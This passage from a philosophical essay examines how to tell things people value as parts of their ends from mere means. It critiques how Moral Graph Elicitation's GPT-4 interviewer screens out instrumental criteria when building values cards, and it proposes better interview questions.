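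The question works well for the driver, who would probably be happy to look out of the side window while her clone watched the road. It also works for the honest friend, because if his clone did all the confiding, the clone would become close to his friend instead of him.

But a person can get many benefits only by doing something herself, and some of these are plainly effects. For example, a patient can't send her clone to take her antibiotics. Edelman also suggests asking about automating the result, which resolves this case because the patient would be glad to recover without tablets. The man who hates running is a harder case. His clone's run would exercise the clone, and a machine could keep him fit but couldn't do his exercise for him.

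People also delegate things that are parts of their ends. Feeding a baby at four in the morning is part of looking after it, but a tired father would gladly leave tonight's feed to his clone. Edelman would ask about the policy as a whole, and the father might refuse to give up every feed permanently. Even so, parents who hire a night nurse for six months haven't stopped looking after their children.

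Someone may also refuse the clone for reasons that have little to do with the policy in question. A woman who hates being a passenger will keep her eyes on the road whoever is driving, because she wants to be in control. She would probably refuse a clone's help with her tax return too.

### Where attention goes

Edelman's last sign is what people notice while they act. The driver keeps some attention on how safe she is, and in heavy rain she watches the road more closely because a crash is more likely. In his notes to the June draft, Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman says that people can't adjust a policy this way when its benefits are diffuse. The honest friend attends to being honest and doesn't check whether the honesty is working.

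One of Edelman's own versions of honesty doesn't fit this. Someone who watches for false impressions has to monitor what her listener believes, which is a result of what she said. Edelman could reply that the listener's understanding is part of being honest, so the speaker isn't looking beyond her honesty. That reply is reasonable, but the interviewer can accept it only if she already knows where honesty stops and its results begin. The same problem arises with Kate, Schmidtz's surgeon, who watches her patient's blood pressure while she operates because she loves surgery and is doing it properly.

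Conversely, people often pay no attention to whether an instrumental means is working. A man may take a blood-pressure tablet with his breakfast for ten years without thinking about his arteries. One of Edelman's examples of a policy is having a lawyer review new contracts. Nobody does this for its own sake, and the point of having the policy is to avoid asking each time whether the review is worthwhile. Since he defines all policies this way, we should expect people to pay little attention to the results of most of them.

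Edelman's notes also explain why the four signs should go together. He asks us to imagine a thousand attentional policies, for cooking, gardening, planning projects and talking about feelings, that reinforce one another and together make a good life. Anyone who adopts one more of them will notice benefits in many places and feel there are more to find. He credits the philosopher Richard Boyd with helping him see this.

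This is a plausible account of why the benefits of honesty are hard to list. But reinforcement is a causal relation, and sleep reinforces almost everything in a good life, including work, health and patience with children. Many people would still give up sleeping if they could be fully rested without it. The Stoics' account of virtue shows that something can be part of a good life and also strengthen the other parts. Edelman's web of benefits is evidence that honesty strengthens the other parts, but he also needs to show that honesty is itself part of a good life.

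### Good friendships and white lies

Edelman claims that honesty is part of *good* relationships, not that it is part of friendship as such. He adds in a footnote, "Good relationships for this agent, at least." This caution seems wise, since plenty of friendships survive lies about money or drink.

The more modest claim makes his questions harder to apply. If honesty is part only of good friendship, the interviewer has to ask whether friendship is lesser without it, instead of whether friendship is impossible without it. But something can also be lesser because it lacks a cause rather than a part. Two friends on different continents who can't afford to fly have less of a friendship than they would like, and air fares are not part of friendship. The interviewer therefore also has to ask why the friendship is lesser. The friends will say that they never see each other and that they miss seeing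 each other.

The words "for this agent" also limit what the interview can establish. One woman may think that friends should tell each other everything, while her sister's best friendship consists of loyalty, teasing and never discussing feelings. Both may be right about their own friendships. An interviewer can learn from each woman what she counts as a good friendship, but not what her friend counts as one, which may be different.

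White lies show why the details matter. Suppose a man knits his friend a jumper, and she tells him she loves it, although she thinks it hideous. She may believe that the lie slightly spoiled something but that hurting him would have been worse. In that case honesty can still be part of the friendship, along with kindness, which mattered more here. If she believes that the lie spoiled nothing, the part she cares about is probably narrower than honesty, such as never deceiving him about anything he will rely on. Edelman's insistence on specific policies helps because an interviewer who recorded only "honesty" would have to conclude that she had contradicted herself.

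The number of lies matters too. Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and described a life we would not wish for our children, in which friends only pretend to admire their art and they never find out. The woman who praised one jumper might be horrified to learn that her friend had been pretending to like her paintings for twenty years. A friendship can survive one lie, as a play can lose a line and still be the same play, but twenty years of lies are more like cutting every line the hero speaks.

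*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on designing AI systems and institutions around what people value, suggests that people can resolve such conflicts by looking for a more comprehensive value. In its example, respect for the person you are talking to explains when to put honesty first and when to put tact first.

This fits the jumper well, but it changes the role of honesty. If the woman is honest *because* she respects her friend, honesty serves a further end, and an interviewer who discards whatever serves a further end would discard it. That would be a mistake, because telling him the truth is usually what respecting him consists in. On this account, honesty is one way of realizing respect, and a tactful lie might occasionally be another.

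### Halfway between a means and an end

In a Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), Edelman returned to the doubt in his Monday and Tuesday story. The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked how Edelman's "sources of meaning" differed from intrinsic values, the things people value for their own sake. Edelman wasn't sure they did, and said that instrumental and intrinsic value form "a bit of a spectrum". He described a dense core of ways of living that reinforce one another and are part of a good life, whereas money is usually a means to one.

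When Greenberg asked for something halfway along the spectrum, Edelman suggested having a life partner. He said people actually value a range of ways of relating and connecting that a partner makes possible. They could piece these together without a partner, but having one is the best way to get them. Greenberg asked whether he meant that when there is realistically only one way to get something, people can treat that way almost as the thing itself. Edelman said it was something like that.

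But something can be the only cause of an effect without being part of it, as when only one drug cures a disease. Edelman's example may seem to fall between causal and constitutive means because "having a partner" has two meanings. If it means having someone who has agreed to share one's life, the agreement makes late conversations and shared holidays possible. If it means the life the two people share, the conversations and holidays are parts of it.

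People can care about honesty to different degrees apart from what it brings them, and their reasons can change slowly. Edelman's Tuesday decision may have begun on Monday evening, when he was still mainly relieved to have cleared the air but was starting to like the way they were talking. Perhaps no one could say exactly when his honesty stopped being instrumental. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) call the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental "a bit vague" in a footnote to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which describes an AI-run interview built on these ideas.

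This vagueness is about why someone wants a thing, and it doesn't make the difference between a part and a cause vague in the same way. On Monday morning, Edelman wanted only to get something off his chest. Telling the truth was already part of being open with his friend, but that wasn't yet why he was doing it.

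## How Moral Graph Elicitation screens out means, and nine cases put through it

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to find out which values AI models should follow. It turns Edelman's idea of attentional policies into an interview that a chatbot can hold with hundreds of people. GPT-4 interviews each participant and writes a *values card*, a short list of what she attends to when she makes a certain kind of choice. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context. Their votes form a *moral graph*, which developers could use to train a model.

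During the interview, before it writes the card, GPT-4 has to discard anything the participant attends to only as a means.

### An open restaurant and an intimate one

Moral Graph Elicitation starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend. She wants one that is open and that allows intimacy. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because opening hours have nothing to do with what she wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

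The word "merely" matters because the intimacy also helps in reconnecting with the friend. A definition that excluded everything useful would exclude the paper's own example of a value. In a footnote to this passage, the paper acknowledges that the distinction is vague and that a proper defence is beyond its scope.

They later add a second condition, so that an attentional policy is *constitutive* if it is not merely instrumental to the choice and the person also considers attending to it "part of living well". A value is a set of constitutive policies that a person often uses together.

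The two conditions can give different results. A man who always takes the blue mug because he likes blue isn't using the colour as a means to anything, but he would hardly call attending to the colour of mugs part of living well. A thrifty woman compares prices only to save money, yet she may think that being careful with money is part of living well. A card that lists "low prices" for her would record a means and miss thrift, which may be one of her values.

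Edelman's textbook, Values-Based Data Science & Design, suggests how to apply the condition about living well. He imagines shopping for breakfast and attending to four things: the cost, how filling the food is, how he will feel after eating it, and whether the taste will carry him away. For each, he asks whether his life would seem lesser if he never attended to it. He answers no for the first two and yes for the last two. The thrifty woman might answer differently about cost, and the interviewer should accept that, since the question is what she counts as living well.

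### The chatbot's last check

Participants in the trial chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one was about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and then tried to find out what the participant herself would pay attention to.

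People tend to answer with goals, rules or slogans, so the designers gave GPT-4 four ways to get past them. It could ask about similar choices the participant had made, the good a rule is meant to enable, a time when she lived by the value, or someone she admires for it. Once it had a list of attentional policies, it was instructed to "sanity check" that they were constitutive for her, not merely instrumental. Another prompt then produced the card, which she could edit until she was satisfied.

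In the check, GPT-4 has to separate values from means, which Edelman had once doubted anyone could do systematically. The paper describes the check in one sentence, omits the wording of the interview prompts for brevity, and refers readers to the project's public code.

The paper prints one complete conversation, with a Christian woman who opened by saying that abortion is murder. When GPT-4 asks about her own decisions, she recalls thinking she was pregnant in college and says she would have had an abortion. She says she was scared and hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. She now looks to the Bible for guidance. Just before producing the card, GPT-4 asks whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she says it does.

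This is a question about benefits, and she would give the same answer whether reading the Bible was part of a faithful life for her or a good way to calm down. GPT-4 never asks her anything that would distinguish the two. It may have made the check without asking her, but then it had little evidence.

One of the four items on her card, "Religious Adherence", is the consequences of *not* adhering to religious beliefs. If she attends to those consequences because she fears punishment, she is like Edelman's driver, who watches the road to avoid crashing. If she attends to them because letting God down would be a loss in itself, the item belongs on the card. What she said doesn't show which reason is hers.

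She also objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim to follow Islam would violate her own faith. GPT-4 explained that the card was about her own values, asked again, and accepted "Yes but only with fellow Christians" as agreement.

### What the trial measured

The trial recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. After GPT-4 merged cards that expressed the same value, the graph contained 85 values and 100 links between them.

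In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. The method scored higher on every question the team compared than a rival process in which people vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, says that 71% felt the process had clarified their thinking. It also cautions that participants were judging only the process, since nobody had yet trained a model on the graph.

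None of these figures measures how accurately GPT-4 told means from values. The 97% is the share of people who got a card, however well or badly GPT-4 had filtered the items on it. The 89.1% is better evidence, because people would probably object to a card full of things they didn't care about. But participants are much more likely to catch a mere means that GPT-4 wrongly kept, which they can see on the card and strike out, than something they value that it wrongly dropped. They have little reason to notice an omission, because a card covers only one value and nobody expects it to list everything.

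Measuring the check's accuracy wouldn't be hard. The team used a separate prompt to rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, from 1 to 5, and could have rated every criterion in the same way. It would be better for trained people to sort the criteria from a sample of conversations without seeing what GPT-4 had done, and then to count the two kinds of error separately. The team could also have run half of the interviews without the check. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post that announced the work, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, asked whether the team had collected data on the effects of sensible changes to the process.

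Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably handle the conversations better, but they would still need instructions on how to treat something that serves a further end by being part of it.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people experience an AI that extracts values from their chats, tries to answer as they would, and explains its understanding to them. The AI draws a graph of what matters to the user, with evidence for each item. An interviewer could likewise show people what the screen discarded and why.

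### Asking for the underlying good

The screen can go wrong before the final check, because GPT-4 may respond to a participant's rule by asking what good thing the rule is there "to enable". This question works well when the rule really is a means. For example, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's report, someone who says the girl should talk to her local religious leader may think she needs wise mentors, and a good mentor needn't be a religious leader.

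Suppose a woman has a rule never to lie to her friends, and she thinks even an undetected lie would spoil something in the friendship. When an interviewer asks what the rule enables, she says close friendship. That is a good answer, but honesty is part of closeness, so an interviewer who records closeness instead of honesty has replaced the part with the whole.

The values card offers some protection because it has to list what she attends to when she is being close to someone, and that list may include honesty. This makes the method better than laddering, in which the interviewer only moves from means to ends. But the protection depends on GPT-4 asking what closeness consists of for her. If it fills in the list from general knowledge, she may get a card about shared laughter and remembering birthdays that leaves out honesty, and she might well approve of it.

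Some rules don't rest on a further value. A man may think he must keep a promise simply because he made it. The institute's report acknowledges in a footnote that such rules exist, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. So the man might get a card about trust. Since he does care about trust, he accepts it, and the survey counts him among the people who feel well represented.

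The designers deliberately substitute one value for another when they think the original is bad. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explained that "making the suckers pay" is not a value by their definition, and that the chatbot should look for a motive others can relate to, such as taking agency over one's situation. This would be accurate for some swindlers, who swindle only as a way to take charge of their lives. Others relish the swindle itself, and their card would leave out what they value. The substitution may be sensible for a project that wants to train an AI model, but it goes beyond removing means.

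The same post warns that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and give people values that aren't theirs. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, a later description of the system, says that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't planting values or choosing ones that merely sound good, but gives no figures.

The second stage can also treat a value as a means. To help participants compare two cards, GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, first identifying what both are "really about". In the paper's example, a person moves from discipline to curiosity. Both are about achievement and personal growth, and the narrator has learned that curiosity is the more powerful "driver" of these. This treats the two values as more and less effective means to the same ends. But a distance runner may think that keeping to her training when she doesn't feel like it is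 a large part of what she has achieved. For her, replacing discipline with curiosity would change the achievement itself, not just how she reached it.

The paper's definition of wisdom doesn't require this. One value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because it clarifies what was really important. Clarifying is much like Wiggins's search for the best specification of a vague end. Whether a participant votes on a clarification or on a comparison of means depends on the story GPT-4 writes.

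### "Because it enables", "as part of" and "in order to"

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman and colleagues come closer than the earlier papers to saying what an interview should record. They criticize economists and AI developers for representing what people care about as a ranking of options. A ranking can't show that someone values honesty *because* it enables trust, family *as part of* a flourishing life, or health *in order to* be present for their children. Of these three reasons, only the one about family is constitutive.

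The paper also gives an example from manners. Given the customs of the theatre, clapping is how an audience expresses appreciation, not something that causes appreciation later. In some places, bowing is how people show respect. An economist who models these customs only as preferences has to say that clapping either gives people some private reward or brings them benefits.

For interviews, the authors propose excluding criteria that are "merely instrumental to some further end", such as acquiring wealth, and including those that are integral to flourishing in some part of life. They state in a footnote that Moral Graph Elicitation filters out instrumental preferences, but report no new test of the filter there. They list as an open question whether values gathered in this way can reliably guide an AI agent as users would want.

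The three phrases also show a gap in the method. A values card holds a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. A link in the moral graph records that people consider one value wiser than another in some context. Neither has a field for recording that one value is part of another. So if GPT-4 finds out that a woman sees honesty as part of friendship, it uses that fact to decide whether honesty stays on the list but doesn't record it. Later readers of the graph can't check the decision, and a model trained on it would have to infer how honesty and friendship are related.

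### Nine answers and two rules

Comparing two simple rules shows what goes wrong when a screen mishandles things valued as parts of an end. Suppose an interviewer asks nine people why they attend to something and takes each answer at its word. Under the coarse rule, she drops anything that serves a further end. Under the fine rule, she drops only what merely causes that end, so she also has to ask whether the thing causes the end or is part of it.

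The restaurant, the honest friend, the run and the tie appeared earlier, but some need more detail. The friend is the woman who would mind an undetected lie. The runner hates running, has no bicycle, and thinks getting some exercise is part of a decent life. The man with the tie would happily go to his interview in an open collar if employers didn't care. The man who practises scales is a retired pianist who loves his quiet half-hour of practice but doesn't mention that. The right verdict is to keep a thing if the person cares about it beyond its usefulness as one route among others.

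| What the person attends to | The reason given | Right verdict | Coarse rule | Fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the restaurant is open | "So that we can get a table" | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Intimacy at dinner | "I want to reconnect with her" | Keep | Drop (wrong) | Keep |
| Honesty with friends | "I want good friendships" | Keep | Drop (wrong) | Keep |
| Going for a run | "I need some exercise" | Drop | Drop | Keep (wrong) |
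| Wearing a tie to an interview | "I want to be properly dressed" | Drop | Drop | Keep (wrong) |
| What a job pays | "I have rent to pay" | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Practising scales | "It keeps my fingers in shape" | Keep | Drop (wrong) | Drop (wrong) |
| Keeping promises to clients | "They would sue me" | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Watching the road | "I don't want to crash" | Drop | Drop | Drop |

| | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
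|---|---|---|
| Coarse rule | 3 (intimacy, honesty, scales) | 0 |
| Fine rule | 1 (scales) | 2 (the run, the tie) |

Each rule gets six of the nine cases right, but the coarse rule does so by dropping all nine. All nine people named a further end, as people usually do when someone asks them why. The coarse rule would keep only what a person can't or won't justify, such as a drink he just enjoys. Both rules would also count money as a value for a miser who says he simply likes having it, even though acquiring wealth is the standard example of something to exclude. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the interviewer wants to know what the miser values or what is worth valuing.

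The fine rule correctly keeps intimacy and honesty. But in the restaurant case, the diner is looking for a place that makes intimacy possible. Low lighting and well-spaced tables help cause an intimate conversation, and that conversation is part of reconnecting, so an interviewer should record the intimacy and leave out the lighting.

The fine rule wrongly keeps the run because the run is the man's exercise. Schmidtz's point that a constitutive end can be replaceable explains the error. The man cares about exercise, and a card that told an AI model to help him find chances to run would annoy him. The rule fails on the tie because the interviewer stops asking questions too early. The tie is part of being properly dressed, but being properly dressed is only a way of getting the job.

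The same thing can happen with watching the road. A driver who says "I'm trying to drive carefully" instead of "I don't want to crash" has named an activity that watching the road is part of. The fine rule would then keep watching the road, although her attitude to the road hasn't changed. Asking "why?" once more would correct this.

Both rules give the wrong result for the pianist because his answer is true but incomplete. He mentioned only that scales keep his fingers in shape, and if an interviewer asks whether scales cause that or are part of it, he will correctly say that they cause it. But a thing can both produce an end and be part of one, as the Stoics said of virtue. The pianist's practice is also part of the kind of day he likes to have.

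People may also give better reasons than their real ones. The man who keeps his promises because clients would sue him might prefer to say that keeping your word is part of being decent. The fine rule would then wrongly accept it, while the coarse rule would correctly drop it, but only by accident.

On balance, the fine rule's mistakes do less harm in an interview where people see their cards. The runner can cross out running if the fine rule wrongly leaves it on the card, but the honest friend may never learn that an interviewer using the coarse rule had removed honesty. The wording "not merely instrumental" is closer to the fine rule, but the trial doesn't show which rule GPT-4 was in effect applying.

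### From honesty to friendship to living well

The condition about living well seems to avoid these errors. The runner should say that running isn't part of living well for him, and the pianist should say that playing scales is. If everyone answered accurately, the interviewer would get all nine cases right.

But people may work out the answer by following a chain. The runner may reason that exercise is part of living well and that running is his exercise, so running is part of living well. The honest friend may reason the same way, from honesty through friendship to living well. In Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman follows such a chain at breakfast, where noticing how food makes him feel is part of eating the way he intends to, and eating is a big part of life. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on what the links in the chain are.

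A component of a component is usually a component of the whole. When a sonata is part of a recital, for example, so is its first measure. Likewise, if honesty is a component of good friendship and good friendship is a component of living well, honesty is a component of living well.

But the middle term has to mean the same thing in both steps. The woman who values honesty thinks it is part of *good* friendship, but she may think a good life needs only friendship of some kind, including the sort in which people play cards together and never confide in one another. Then honesty would improve her friendships, but her life could still be a good one without it. An interviewer can find out by asking whether she means honest friendships when she says that a good life includes friendship.

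A chain that passes through a realization holds only in a weaker sense. On a good Tuesday, the man's run is his exercise and his exercise is part of the day, so the run is part of that day, much as golf is part of the holiday in Ackrill's example. But his good days don't require running, because he could get his exercise on the bicycle. If an interviewer asks whether running is "part of living well", he could truthfully say yes, meaning that it is part of how he lives, or no, meaning that he could live as well without it. For a values card, the interviewer needs to know whether he could live as well without running.

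One causal link is enough to make a chain instrumental. A tie is part of an outfit, the outfit helps a man get a job, and the job may be a large part of his life, but the tie is only a means to the job and to everything later in the chain. But an interviewer who finds that honesty serves friendship by causing trust should still check whether honesty is also part of friendship.

Long chains also make the question harder to answer. A pianist knows at once that a sonata without its first measure is incomplete. But if she were asked whether her *life* would be lesser without that measure, she might reasonably find the question absurd, because the loss is too small to notice at that scale. She can judge a part more easily against the nearest whole it belongs to.

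Edelman and colleagues describe values as "densely connected" and say that they "mutually constitute each other". If "constitute" means being part of, two different values can't literally constitute each other. If honesty is one part of friendship among others, friendship isn't part of honesty. But two values can strengthen each other, or both be parts of something larger, as in the paper's own example, where integrity requires both honesty and courage.

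Even when a part of a part is also part of the whole, someone who values the whole for itself may not value that smaller part for itself. Moore's warning about organic wholes applies at every step, so a woman may value her life, her friendships within it and the honesty within those, and still find no value in a particular awkward conversation that honesty required.

### Questions that would do better

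An interviewer could do better than either rule by asking about the nearest end first, imagining that end without the thing, and only then going further up. The questions would run roughly like this:

1. "What is this for, and what would count as having it?" The honest friend says good friendships, and then says what a good one is like.
2. "Suppose you had that without this. Would anything be missing?" The interviewer should use an ordinary situation that could really happen, such as a lie that the friend never discovers, or a restaurant owner who lets the two friends in after closing time.
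3. "What would be missing?" If the person names a further benefit, the interviewer supposes that this comes anyway and asks again. If she names the thing itself, or says that it would no longer be the same end, the thing stays.
4. "Would another way of doing it suit you just as well?" If so, the interviewer records the general end and notes the thing as one way of reaching it.
5. "And why does that end matter to you?" The interviewer goes up one step and repeats the questions until she reaches something that the person wants for its own sake.
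6. "I've left these out because they seemed to be only useful. Do any of them belong?"

The second question is enough to screen out the means in most of the nine cases. The diner doesn't need opening hours if the owner lets her in, and the translator doesn't need a fee if her bills are paid. The man with nervous clients would break a promise if he were sure they wouldn't sue, and the driver would look at the view if the car couldn't crash. The runner would miss nothing if he had a bicycle, so his card should say exercise. The man with the tie loses nothing if he is properly dressed without it, and the fifth question also screens out being properly dressed. But the diner says that an evening without any intimacy wouldn't be reconnecting, and the pianist, told that his fingers will stay supple without practice, says he would still miss his half-hour.

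The order of the questions matters. If the interviewer first asked whether another way would do, the honest friend might think of loyalty as another way of being a good friend and give up honesty. She is less likely to do that once she has pictured the lie.

The sixth question deals with the errors that the trial's survey could hardly detect. It would take a participant perhaps a minute, and every item she put back would also show the designers where their screen was failing.

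These questions have weaknesses too. "Would anything be missing?" invites a yes, particularly from someone who wants to seem principled, so an interviewer might ask half of the participants whether everything would be all right instead. A driver who likes to be in control may say that she would miss watching the road. The questions also won't screen out things a person wants for bad reasons, since a swindler could truthfully say that he would miss the swindling even if the money came anyway.

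They are also untested. A fair trial would compare them with the screen in Moral Graph Elicitation on the same people, use judges who didn't know which interview each list came from, and count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately. It would need some cases like the pianist's, where the first reason a person gives is true but leaves out the one that matters.
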